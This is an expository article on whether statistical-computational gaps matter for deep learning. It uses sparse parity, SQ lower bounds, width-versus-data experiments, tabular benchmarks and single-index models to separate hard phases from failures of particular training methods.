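# Whether statistical-computational gaps matter for practical deep learning

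## What a statistical-computational gap is and how it could affect deep learning

A statistical-computational gap is a range of conditions in which a data set holds enough information to answer a question, but no known algorithm can find the answer in a reasonable time. Research on these gaps combines mathematical statistics, which studies how much data a question requires, with computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation an answer requires. A research community devoted to both has existed for only about a decade and has found apparent gaps in dozens of standard problems, such as identifying the few measurements that drive an outcome. In the 2024 workshop report *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference*, Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues observe that efficient algorithms can need orders of magnitude more data than the theoretical minimum, and conclude that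 the limit for efficient algorithms is the one that matters in practice.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Gradient descent trains it by changing the weights in many small steps, each of which lowers the error on the training examples. Training even an elaborate network this way means running an algorithm for a limited number of steps, so it cannot solve a problem that no efficient algorithm can solve. In *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, Misiakiewicz (2025) lists three things that can limit a trained model's performance: the network cannot express the right function, there are too few examples, or training cannot find good weights in the time available. He regards the success of deep learning as more of a computational mystery than a statistical one.

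If these gaps occur in real data, a network could fail at a task even though it has enough data to solve it in principle, and a modest amount of extra data could then let it succeed. It is not yet known whether this happens outside constructed problems. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review by Maleki, Sen and ten other statisticians, lists the role of these gaps in deep learning as an open question.

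### The thresholds

Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the input (how many numbers describe one example) and δ = n/d. The *statistical threshold* is the amount of data below which no method can recover the hidden structure, even one that tries every possibility. The *algorithmic threshold* is the amount above which some known efficient algorithm succeeds, and below which none is known or expected to. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The range between the two thresholds is the *hard phase*, and its width is the gap. Some papers, such as *Notes on Computational-to-Statistical Gaps* (Bandeira, Perry and Wein, 2018), vary the strength of the signal instead of the number of examples, but the thresholds and the gap are defined in the same way.

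A standard example of a statistical-computational gap is the planted clique problem, which opens Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025). It starts with a network in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is linked. Some nodes are then chosen as a hidden group and all linked to one another. In a network of a million nodes, exhaustive search can identify the hidden group once it has more than about 40 members, because fully linked groups that large hardly ever arise by chance. The known fast algorithms need a group on the order of 1,000, the square root of a million, and decades of research have not lowered that figure in any essential way.

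Deep learning adds a *training threshold*, the amount of data above which a given network, trained by a given gradient method, succeeds. This threshold depends on the training recipe as well as the problem, so it changes with the loss function and the starting weights. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compare it with the algorithmic threshold for phase retrieval, a problem where the label is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. The goal is weak recovery, an estimate whose overlap with the hidden direction stays above zero as d grows. The best efficient method needs δ of 0.5, while a single artificial neuron that starts from random weights needs about 6. At d = 4,000, that is 2,000 examples for the best method and about 24,000 for the neuron.

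A training threshold cannot stay below the algorithmic threshold. If training a network succeeded there in a reasonable number of steps, the training procedure would itself be a known efficient algorithm, and the algorithmic threshold would be lowered to match.

### Sparse parity

A simple example of the hard phase is the problem of finding which bits determine a label. Each input is a string of d independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is the XOR of the bits at k fixed positions, so it is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner must find the k positions from labeled inputs. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, there are about 8.25 trillion candidate subsets.

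A small number of examples is enough to determine the right subset. A wrong subset predicts a random example's label correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Since 2^43 is about 8.8 trillion, 43 bits are enough to identify the right subset, and after 60 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is less than 1 in 100,000. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, each label provides at most 0.53 bits, so the minimum rises only to about 81 examples. With 200 such examples, the true subset will match roughly 180 labels, while the best of the trillions of wrong ones will almost certainly match fewer than 160.

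The correct subset is hard to find because a search can't tell when it is close. A subset with four of the five positions right agrees with the labels exactly half of the time, which is no better than a subset with none right. As k grows, the work of searching grows much faster than the amount of data needed. Going from k = 5 to k = 10 raises the information needed from 43 bits to 78, while the number of candidates rises to about 2.6 × 10^23.

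Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, review the best methods known. Trying every subset takes time of order (d/k)^k. At a constant noise rate, using matrix multiplication lowers the exponent from k to about 0.8k. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, leaving out constant factors, this cuts the number of steps from 320 billion to 1.6 billion, but the exponent is still proportional to k. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists finding a polynomial-time method for any k that grows with d as a long-standing open problem.

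If k stays fixed while d grows, d^k is a polynomial in d, so Misiakiewicz counts this case as having no gap. The formal gap exists only when k grows with d. The practical difficulty depends instead on how many subsets must be checked. An ordinary computer can check 8.25 trillion subsets, while 2.6 × 10^23 would keep even one of the largest supercomputers busy for days or months.

### What noise does

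Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the secret subset. This method solves linear equations by removing one unknown at a time, and each example is a linear equation because XOR is addition in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The equation has d unknowns, one per position, and an unknown is 1 if its position belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. About 1,010 examples almost certainly give enough independent equations, and the calculation takes around a billion elementary steps whether k is 5 or 500.

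Even then, a gap can remain. About 50 noise-free examples are enough to determine the answer, but elimination needs about 1,000. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that works with sample sizes in between, even when k grows only as fast as the logarithm of d.

With elimination, a single wrong label can also corrupt the entire solution. The obvious fix is to draw new batches of d examples until one has no wrong labels. At d = 1,000, this takes about three attempts when 0.1 percent of the labels are wrong, about 23,000 at 1 percent, and more than 10^45 at 10 percent. Chen and colleagues do better by guessing a small set of positions that might contain the secret ones and running elimination on those alone. At 10 percent noise and k = 5, this requires solving on the order of a billion systems of 50 equations, far fewer than the 8.25 trillion subsets. But the number of attempts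 still grows as d^k, so an input ten times as long needs 100,000 times as many.

Whether parity is easy or hard to learn therefore depends on how clean the labels are and which algorithms we allow. Both conditions matter for neural networks, because their data are rarely clean and their training method is very different from Gaussian elimination.

### What counts as evidence of hardness

Nobody can prove that the hard phase is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, because such a proof would settle P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science. Researchers instead prove that large classes of algorithms fail, or that one problem is at least as hard as another.

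Statistical query (SQ) algorithms are the class closest to neural networks. An SQ algorithm picks a function of the input and the label, and receives only the average of that function over the data, not individual examples. The average can be off by up to some tolerance τ. Gradient descent is similar, because a gradient is an average over examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) argues that an SQ algorithm can carry out any gradient method that works from approximate gradients. When the target is a parity, one query can single out only about 1/τ² candidate parities, because any two different parities are uncorrelated on random bits. According to a bound in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), an SQ algorithm that makes T queries can succeed only if T/τ² is at least of order d^k. A smaller τ allows fewer queries but requires more data, since measuring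 an average to within τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because that method uses each example exactly. In principle, it need not apply to neural networks either. An earlier result, cited in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), implies that with a sufficiently contrived architecture and initialization, ordinary stochastic gradient descent (which computes each step from a few examples) can imitate Gaussian elimination and learn any parity, though no practitioner would build such a network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly interprets SQ hardness as a weak gradient signal rather than an unconditional limit on computation. SQ bounds can also overstate how many samples are needed. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a hidden direction in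 noisy four-way arrays of numbers, where SQ algorithms need at least about d³ samples but simple eigenvector-type methods need only about d².

A newer test treats an algorithm as a polynomial in the data and measures a task's difficulty by the degree required. The working guess is that if no polynomial of degree around log d can do a task, no polynomial-time algorithm can. Wein lists dozens of problems in which this guess agrees with the best known algorithms, and partly explains the agreement by showing that polynomials of that degree can imitate most of the standard tools. One exception is telling a solvable system of three-variable XOR equations from a random one, where low-degree polynomials need about d^1.5 equations but Gaussian elimination needs only somewhat more than d. With a little noise in the equations, elimination fails and d^1.5 again looks like the true limit. Samuel Hopkins's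 precise version of the guess, from 2018, excluded such cases by requiring that the problem tolerate some noise. A construction from error-correcting codes refuted that version about seven years later.

Reductions instead turn any fast algorithm for a new problem into a fast algorithm for an old one, usually planted clique, so if the old problem is hard, the new one is too. Wein calls this perhaps the gold standard, though it works mainly for problems similar in structure to planted clique. Together, these lines of evidence make a good case that hard phases exist, but this remains a conjecture outside the restricted classes of algorithms.

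### Where statisticians see the limits

Most of the theory assumes simple data. Maleki and colleagues point out that the usual models have independent observations of a single kind, free of outliers and contamination, and that real applications rely on far more complex models, such as neural networks. The hard phase in the parity problem, for example, depends on each bit being 1 exactly half the time, a balance that natural data may never have. If each bit were 1 a quarter of the time, each of the five secret bits would correlate with the label by about 0.04, even with a tenth of the labels wrong, and the other 995 bits would not correlate with it at all. About 20,000 examples would then be enough to pick out the five one by one, with no search.

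Experts differ on what hardness results imply for real problems. Wein argues that if an idealized version of a real problem is hard, the real one is presumably harder still, and that one should look for ways to make it easier, such as collecting more data. Bandeira and colleagues start from the repeated observation that people solve computational tasks on real data far faster than worst-case theory suggests, because nobody designed the data to be difficult. The two positions are compatible, since hardness on typical random data is a much stronger finding than hardness in the worst case. But Wein's inference holds only if the real problem has no helpful structure that the idealized version leaves out, and whether this is true of images and language is disputed.

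Another difficulty is that hardness makes sense only for a family of problems. If a problem has only one possible answer, a program can print it without using any data. In the parity problem, the family is the 8.25 trillion subsets. There is one English language and, roughly speaking, one stock of natural photographs, so anyone who claims to have found a hard phase in either needs to say what the family is. Wein adds that gaps tend to arise when the number of unknowns grows along with the data, rather than when examples keep arriving from one fixed distribution.

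Finally, a problem in the "easy" phase, where a polynomial-time algorithm exists, can still be impractical for anyone training a model. Theorists often take the sum-of-squares method, a sequence of ever larger convex optimization problems, as a stand-in for the best that any efficient algorithm can do. Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate that running it at degree 6 on 100 variables would take about a petabyte of memory. They also quote a report of trouble running it at degree 4 on 16 variables on a university cluster. They see a shortage of algorithms that are both statistically optimal and usable.

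### Three claims to keep apart

Talk of gaps in deep learning tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that natural data contain hard phases. To support it, researchers have to show that a real data set contains the relevant information and that efficient methods in general, not just one network, cannot extract it.

Another possibility is that trained networks follow algorithmic thresholds, succeeding and failing under about the same conditions as the best efficient algorithms. Researchers can test this on artificial data, where they know the thresholds. In the phase retrieval result, the answer depends on whether one compares how the number of examples grows with d or the number itself. The neuron and the best algorithm both need a number proportional to d, but the neuron needs twelve times as many.

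The boldest claim is that thresholds explain sudden jumps in what models can do. For this to be true, a real model must have crossed a threshold as it grew, and the jump must have come at that point. The claim could hold even if natural data contained no hard phase, because training can have a sharp threshold on a problem that other algorithms can solve efficiently. The first two claims could also be true even if the jumps people notice have some other cause.

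### Five explanations of a late success

Suppose a model fails at a task, and a later model, trained at a larger scale, succeeds. "Scale" usually means more data, a larger network and more computation all at once, so success alone doesn't show which of them mattered. There are at least five explanations, and they differ in which changes should have made the first model succeed.

| Explanation of the failure | What should bring success | What should not help |
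|---|---|---|
| The data lacked the information | More examples, or cleaner ones | Any other method or model on the same examples, exhaustive search included |
| Every known efficient algorithm fails | More data or extra hints; exhaustive search, if anyone can afford it | Any other efficient method on the same examples |
| Only this training method fails | Another efficient method on the same examples, or a changed training recipe | A larger model, unless its size also changes how training proceeds |
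| The model was too small to represent the solution | A larger model on the same examples | More data or longer training at the same size |
| The score hid steady gains | Nothing: a finer score already shows steady improvement where the reported one is flat | (The question does not arise) |

Most of these are easy to tell apart in the parity problem with d = 1,000. Given 30 noise-free examples and k = 5, about 7,700 wrong subsets still fit perfectly, so no method can identify the correct one from the data. Given 300 examples at k = 10 with a tenth of the labels wrong, the data do determine the answer, but every known method requires a very large search that grows steeply with k. Given 2,000 noise-free examples of that same parity, Gaussian elimination finds the subset easily, while a method that uses only noisy gradients still faces the d^k bound. A network with one linear unit fails because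 it cannot represent the XOR of even two bits.

Whether a case counts as a hard phase or a failure of one training method depends on which algorithms people have found so far. A single efficient method that works on the same data moves the case from the first category to the second. Anyone who claims a hard phase should therefore have tried methods quite unlike the one that failed.

Model size is also an unreliable test, because a larger network may succeed where a smaller one fails even though the smaller one could have represented the solution. Misiakiewicz illustrates this with an old result about logical formulas. The rules to be learned consist of k alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such a rule if it has to state its answer in the same form. An efficient algorithm exists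 if the answer can come from a broader class of formulas, but the number of examples required rises from about kd to about d^k. The smaller class already contained the right answer, but the larger one made an answer easier to find. Showing that a model was too small therefore requires evidence that no setting of its weights would have worked.

The way a task is scored can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, an answer earns credit only if every step is right, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right half of the time scores 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per step it scores 11 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 60 percent. Plotted against scale, the score would look as if the model had suddenly acquired a skill, even though its accuracy per step had risen steadily. Researchers can check for this by measuring accuracy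 on the individual steps. If that is also flat and then rises abruptly, the scoring method did not cause the jump, and one of the other four explanations must account for it.

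## Sparse parity and tabular data

Sparse parity is a convenient first test of whether trained networks follow the theory, because researchers choose d and k and know how much data other methods need. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and five colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on it. They trained online, with a fresh batch of random examples at every step, so the number of steps also determined the amount of data.

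The researchers tried 15 configurations. Six were standard networks with one hidden layer that was 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons wide. Eight were single neurons with an unusual response, such as a sine wave, and one multiplied k weighted sums together. The problems had 10, 20 or 30 bits and a k of 2, 3 or 4. The researchers also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 examples, the loss function, and how they drew the starting weights. A configuration passed if, at the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs classified all 8,192 test examples correctly within 100,000 steps.

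All 15 configurations passed in every combination, though a configuration could pass even if four out of five runs failed. Three other configurations were less reliable. Networks with only k neurons, the fewest that can represent the answer, needed batches of at least 16, and a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) also needed a more elaborate optimizer.

For a given k, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent that increased with k. The same kind of growth applies to SQ algorithms, which is why Barak and colleagues describe their networks as learning "near the computational limit". The networks with standard neurons trained much faster when k was small, even though nothing in their architecture or starting weights favors rules that depend on only a few bits.

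The pattern held only on small problems. As d grew further at a fixed learning rate, the exponent rose, so training fell further behind the theoretical rate. The problems were also easy for other methods. With 30 bits and k = 4, there are 27,405 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly, and 25 noise-free examples would nearly always be enough to identify the right one. A network that trains on batches of 32 for the full 100,000 steps sees 3.2 million examples.

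### How gradient descent finds the secret bits

The networks succeed because of a small difference in the gradient. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the XOR of the k secret bits becomes their product, which is the label. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active whenever most of the bits are +1. If the loss rewards agreement between the output and the label, the gradient for the weight on a given bit is, apart from its sign, the average over all examples of the label times that bit, counting examples where the neuron is inactive as 0.

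For a secret bit, this product contains the same bit twice. Both +1 and −1 square to 1, so the bit cancels and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, nothing cancels and the product has k + 1 bits. The majority value of the bits correlates slightly with a product of a few bits, and the correlation shrinks quickly as the product gets longer. The gradient is therefore larger on the secret bits than on the others, a difference Barak and colleagues call the *Fourier gap*.

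For d = 31 and k = 4, the exact formula gives a gradient of about 0.0025 on each secret bit and 0.0003 on each of the other 27. A single example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so the noise is hundreds of times larger than the signal. Averaging over about 80,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and identifying the four bits reliably takes several times more. For a fixed k, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d^(k−1). If k is odd, both gradients are zero by symmetry, and the neuron needs a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) to receive any signal.

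In practice, a batch is far too small to show the Fourier gap, and each step moves the weights mostly at random. But the random moves partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The small pushes on the secret bits add up in proportion to the number of steps. The weights on the secret bits eventually outgrow all the others, and the loss begins to fall only after that. The team also found that the Fourier gap tends to widen during training, which their theory doesn't explain.

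The error stays near 50 percent for most of this time because the label depends on all k bits at once. Barak and colleagues proved this for an idealized network that splits the input into k equal groups, with one secret bit in each, and multiplies together one weighted sum per group. The gradient on each secret bit's weight is the product of the other k − 1 secret weights, so growth in any one of them speeds up the rest. If all weights start at 1 and k = 4, each secret weight v grows at rate v³, which is slow at first and then extremely fast. But a weighted sum reliably has the right sign only once its secret weight outweighs the combined effect of the other bits in its group. With 400 bits, the error is still above 49 percent after 95 percent of the training time and about 39 percent after 99 percent, and then it drops to zero.

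This example shows that error can fall suddenly without a sudden change inside the network. The weights change smoothly throughout, and plotting them would reveal progress before the error falls. Barak and colleagues found that even a crude measure, the largest change in any weight since the start of training, rises while the loss is flat. It also looks clearly different from the same measure in a network trained on random labels.

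The plateau depends on the network as well as the problem. When the neurons raised their weighted sum to the k-th power, in layers of 100 or 1,000, the error fell steadily from the beginning, even though the parity problem was the same and just as hard for SQ algorithms.

Their proofs cover less than their experiments do. For standard networks, the guarantee requires starting weights of +1 or −1 and batches of around d^k examples, which are large enough to reveal the secret bits in a single step. It doesn't explain why training also works with one example at a time and ordinary random weights. The proofs allow any batch size only for the idealized network.

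### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues ran a million trials and saw no successes near the start, though some runs took much longer than usual. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that noise moves the weights around until they reach the solution by chance. If training were like trying subsets at random, about 1 percent of runs, or 10,000 in a million, would finish within the first 1 percent of the average time.

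The timing also depended mostly on the starting weights. Runs with the same starting weights but different random training examples finished at similar times, while runs with different starting weights varied widely. This fits a process that amplifies a signal already present at the start, since some starting weights give a larger Fourier gap than others.

A third test varied the width from one neuron to 3 million, on problems with k = 3 and 30 to 50 bits. The number of steps leveled off at large widths, whereas independent search by each neuron should be about a thousand times faster with a thousand times as many neurons. Extra neurons mainly prevented the very slow runs.

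A network with 100 neurons learned a 50-bit parity with k = 3 even when 49 percent of the training labels were wrong. The networks were therefore not performing Gaussian elimination, which would be hopeless at that noise level. Averaging still works, but the correlation between the labels and the true parity falls to 0.02, so it needs about 2,500 times as many examples as it would with clean labels to reach the same precision.

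### Four resources and a lower bound

Fresh examples at every step are a luxury, and they make it impossible to tell a shortage of data from a shortage of training time. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, separated the two by training on a fixed set of examples. They first restated the SQ limit as a bound on four resources: the number of adjustable weights r, the number of training steps T, the precision τ of the gradient (which, as before, takes about n = 1/τ² examples), and the probability of success q. Their result is that if

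rT/(τ²q) ≤ ½ × (number of possible subsets),

then for at least one choice of secret bits, training can run for all T steps without learning anything about them, with probability at least 1 − q.

The proof is a counting argument. Only part of each weight's gradient depends on the labels. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the square of that part, averaged over all possible secret subsets, is at most 1 divided by the number of subsets. Adding this up over r weights and T steps gives at most rT divided by the number of subsets. If that total is small enough compared with τ², then for at least one subset, every gradient in the run stays within τ of its value without labels, and noise of size τ can hide the difference completely.

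The bound accounts for the probability of success, q, as well as the effort put into training. If one success in a million runs is enough, q is one in a million and the left side becomes a million times larger, so the bound rules out far less. Someone could also try many random starts and keep the one that works.

How much the bound excludes depends heavily on d and k. In the table, n replaces 1/τ² and q is 0.5.

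| Problem | Half the subsets | Network and training | rTn/q | Does the bound apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 50, k = 3 | 9,800 | 10 neurons (521 weights), 1 step, 32 examples | 33,344 | No |
| d = 1,000, k = 5 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 1,000 weights, 100,000 steps, 10,000 examples | 2 × 10^12 | Yes |
| d = 1,000, k = 5 | 4.1 × 10^12 | 1,000 neurons (about a million weights), same training | 2 × 10^15 | No |
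| d = 1,000, k = 10 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1,000 neurons, same training | 2 × 10^15 | Yes |

With d = 50 and k = 3, the bound rules out almost nothing. The small network in the table fails to meet it only if training stops after one step on nine or fewer examples. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, the bound rules out a model with 1,000 weights, but that is a single neuron, since each neuron has one weight per input bit. A layer of 1,000 neurons meets the bound unless training stops within about 200 steps. At k = 10, the same network would need tens of millions of times more resources to meet it.

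The SQ bound doesn't strictly determine which parities an ordinary network can learn. Its proof lets an adversary choose the noise, while real sampling noise is random. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* notes that SQ hardness results therefore don't apply directly to standard gradient descent. The same paper observes that the SQ argument doesn't cover the parity of all d bits, because there is only one such parity, yet in practice this parity is no easier for gradient methods to learn than parities of fewer bits.

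### How width substitutes for data

Edelman and colleagues showed that a wide network can succeed with less data because some of its neurons start with favorable weights. Suppose each neuron starts with weights of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. If those s bits include all k secret ones, the neuron can find them from about s^(k−1) examples instead of d^(k−1), because it only has to search s bits instead of d. Each neuron has about a (s/d)^k chance of starting this way, so the network must be wide enough to contain one that does.

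For d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 100, about one neuron in 10,000 starts out connected to all four secret bits. A layer of a few tens of thousands of neurons will probably contain several of these, and the data requirement falls by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants. The full guarantee includes an extra factor of about d² in the number of examples, but the team says a modified training method could remove that factor.

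Each neuron can also start on fewer than k bits. A neuron that starts on two of the secret bits has only k − 2 left to learn. This reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about d² and increases the required width by about the same factor. But the proof covers only one training step, after which some part of the network approximates the parity. It does not show that further training will isolate that part.

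In both schemes the extra neurons act as parallel attempts. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a thousand times as many neurons don't learn a thousand times faster, but the difference probably comes from the data. When every step uses fresh examples, even a neuron with a weak signal can average away the noise by training longer. Training longer on a fixed data set never averages out its noise, so success depends on whether some neuron starts with a strong enough signal.

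In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) refine the trade-off between width and examples. They define a network's effective width as the number of independent functions needed to approximate all its neurons' responses. They argue for counting these functions instead of neurons, because neurons that respond almost identically provide almost the same information. For fixed k, they find that effective width times the number of fresh examples must be about d^(k−1), apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and k = 4, for example, the product is about a million, so a network with ten times the effective width needs a tenth as many examples.

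They reach this rate by choosing the groups of bits systematically instead of at random, so that for each secret bit, some neuron always covers the k − 1 others needed to reveal it. Their result rests on assumptions that may not hold in ordinary training. The formal bound applies to a single gradient measurement with worst-case noise, and they assume that information from successive steps adds up as if the network did not change between steps. They also ignore differences in the signs of weights. They consider it an open question whether training on individual examples obeys SQ-type limits.

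### What 200,000 training runs showed

Edelman and colleagues trained networks about 200,000 times to see whether ordinary training makes the same trade. In most runs, they trained a network with one hidden layer on a parity with 50 to 300 bits and a k of 3 or 4. They varied the training set from 100 to a million examples and the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons, running each setting 50 times. They counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10 percent or less within 100,000 steps.

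Wider networks needed less data. At every data size, the success rate rose with width, apart from differences small enough to be chance, and in some cases it went from 0 to 100 percent. If large networks failed by memorizing the training set, one would expect the success rate to fall with width. Starting each neuron with weights on only two randomly chosen input bits helped further, especially on larger problems where standard starting weights no longer worked.

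With 100 bits and k = 4, some of these networks succeeded in nearly every run on 2,000 examples, while a single ordinary neuron needs roughly a million (d^(k−1)) by the rough scaling above. Other methods need far fewer than 2,000. A computer can quickly check all 3.9 million possible subsets, and about 35 noise-free examples are nearly always enough to identify the right one. Gaussian elimination needs a little over 100 examples.

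The network therefore needs more training data than two other methods do. Of the five explanations in the introduction, a failure of the training method would account for the network failing at 500 examples, because an ordinary computer can easily find the answer.

The lower bound doesn't explain these failures either. The largest problem in the sweep has 300 bits and k = 4, which gives 331 million subsets, and the narrowest network has about 3,000 weights. Over 100,000 steps, rT is 300 million, which exceeds half the number of subsets even before counting the examples. The bound therefore excludes none of the runs at the full training length, and the networks that failed did so for reasons specific to how they were trained.

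In several settings, networks began to succeed as the data set grew, failed on larger sets, and succeeded again on still larger ones, so no single data set size separated failure from success. Edelman and colleagues could not explain this, but found that the boundaries moved with the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Near the smallest workable data sets, where less data meant much longer training, they also saw grokking, an often sudden fall in test error long after the network has fitted its training examples.

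More recent work has reproduced sharp transitions on parity but has not settled what limits training. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) mapped the transition from high to low error while varying the amount of data and the random noise added during training. A simplified theory with one extra set of parameters predicted where the transition occurred and how sharp it was, and reproduced a range in which moderate noise lowered the number of examples needed. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes d^(k−1) training steps as a conjectured minimum for networks of fixed size with standard starting weights, proved only under particular assumptions.

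The benefits of width may also have a limit. In experiments with k = 3 and 10 bits, Singh and colleagues found that increasing the effective width kept making networks fit the training data faster, but beyond a certain point it no longer made them succeed on new data sooner. They suspect that the output layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to guide the hidden layer. The task has only 120 possible subsets, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

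Most parity experiments are small in this sense. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses parity to test a modified training method, and its largest problem, 50 bits with k = 4, has 230,300 subsets. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies grokking on 40 bits with k = 3, which gives 9,880 subsets. These experiments are useful for studying how networks train and how the difficulty grows with d and k, but because exhaustive search can solve problems of this size, they don't show a network working where every practical method fails.

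### Wide networks on real tables

Edelman and colleagues then asked whether the lessons from parity would help with real tabular data, in which each column has its own meaning, such as a person's age or income. Neural networks often do worse on such data than methods based on decision trees. Sparse parity shares the three features of tables that a 2022 benchmark study gave as the reasons: the individual columns matter, many columns are useless, and the answer can change abruptly as a value crosses a cutoff.

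The test used 16 classification tasks from that benchmark, including credit scoring, electricity prices and particle physics. Their tables had between 8 and 420 columns and between 3,434 and 940,160 examples. The team trained networks with one to three hidden layers and up to 30,000 neurons per layer, plus a few wider ones. Some networks had standard starting weights, while in others each neuron started with weights on only two or four inputs. To simulate a shortage of data, the team also trained on random fractions of each table, down to a thousandth, and repeated each setting 100 times.

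Making the network wider helped in almost every case. Sparse starting weights helped on some tables, most clearly when the training set was very small. When trained on all the data, the best network had a lower error than the earlier benchmark's tuned network on 12 of the 16 tables and tied on one, although the two studies split their data differently.

The main baseline was a tuned random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table compares the best network's median test error with the best forest's.

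| Share of training data | Network better | Forest better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 percent | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 2 | 14 | 0 |

With all the data, only six of these differences exceed two percentage points, three in favor of each method. The network's largest advantage was on a table of forest cover types, where its error was 6.3 percent against 19.1 percent for the random forest. But the random forest's error was already 18.9 percent with a tenth of the data, which suggests that its settings limited its accuracy. The networks had a lower error than the best method in the earlier benchmark on 6 of 16 tables, though the data splits again differed. That best method was usually a form of boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

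These gains are useful in practice, but they are not evidence that the tables contain a hard phase, where every known efficient method would fail. Networks fell furthest behind when data was scarce, and on 14 of the 16 tables an efficient method outperformed them with the same small samples, which suggests a weakness in the networks' training.

The usual way to build a decision tree is to split on one column at a time, choosing the split that best separates the labels. On a sparse parity with balanced random bits, no single column is related to the label, so the first split is a guess. Since forests do well on these tables, single columns or simple combinations of them must carry much of the signal. A parity-like pattern could still account for part of the remaining error, but nobody knows how much of that error is avoidable. On a table of hospital records for diabetes patients, a hundredfold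 increase in data lowered the network's error only from 40.7 to 39.1 percent and the forest's from 40.6 to 39.1, possibly because the columns don't contain the information needed to predict the label more accurately.

Sparse starting weights could also help for a reason unrelated to hardness. Each neuron starts as a function of only two columns, which suits any data where individual columns matter, including data that is easy to learn. The link to the theory is also limited because the parity proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, which did worse than deeper networks of the same width on almost all the tabular datasets.

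A direct test would look for a set of columns that together predict the label when no smaller subset does, then check whether exhaustive search finds it at sample sizes where both networks and forests miss it. This search is feasible for most of these tables. All but one have at most about 55 columns, which gives 26,235 sets of three, though numerical columns also require a search over cutoffs. The exception, a table from drug research, has 420 columns and only 3,434 examples, which gives 12.3 million sets of three. It is also the only table on which the network had the lower error at all three data sizes in the comparison. Its many columns and few examples make it the most plausible of the 16 tables in which to look for a real search problem, but a network's lead over a forest could have many other causes.

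## How the training recipe changes the data needed to learn one hidden direction

When a learner has to find a hidden direction, rather than a set of positions as in sparse parity, theorists can calculate how much data each training recipe needs. The amounts differ widely for the same problem. The standard setting is the *single-index model*. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The hidden direction u is a vector of d weights with length 1, and z is the sum of the entries of x weighted by u. The label is g(z) for some fixed function g, sometimes with noise added. The phase retrieval problem from the introduction is the case g(z) = z².

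In principle, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn u, because u has only d unknown entries. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes a search that achieves this by covering the space of directions with a fine grid and keeping the direction that fits the data best. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so the search is infeasible for large d. The number of examples an efficient method needs depends on g.

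### The information exponent and the generative exponent

Theorists measure the difficulty of g with Hermite polynomials. The first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. When z is Gaussian, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and any reasonable g can be written in exactly one way as a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. The *information exponent* of g is the lowest positive degree with a nonzero weight in this sum. It is 1 for tanh, 2 for z² and 3 for He₃.

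If the exponent is 1, the direction u is easy to find by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. The average points along u, and a number of examples proportional to d makes it accurate. If the exponent is 2, this average tends to zero, but a similar calculation that averages products of pairs of input entries finds u from roughly as many examples. For He₃, both averages tend to zero.

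The first average fails on He₃ because its terms cancel. The label has the opposite sign to z when z lies between −√3 and √3, which happens about 92 percent of the time. In the other 8 percent of cases, the label has the same sign as z and is large enough for these cases to cancel the rest exactly. Replacing each label with its sign, +1 or −1, prevents this exact cancellation. The average of sign times input then has a component of length 0.44 along the hidden axis (pointing backward), while the sampling noise has a length of about √(d/n). When d = 1,000, an estimate from 5,000 noise-free examples therefore has an overlap of about 0.7 with the hidden axis.

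The *generative exponent* accounts for such tricks. It is the lowest information exponent that can be obtained by applying a function to the label, so for He₃ it is 1. According to Bruna and Hsu's survey, if the generative exponent p is at least 2, SQ algorithms and low-degree polynomials need at least about d^(p/2) examples, and a known method achieves this rate. Every polynomial g has a generative exponent of at most 2. For He₃, the statistical and algorithmic thresholds are therefore both proportional to d, apart from possible logarithmic factors.

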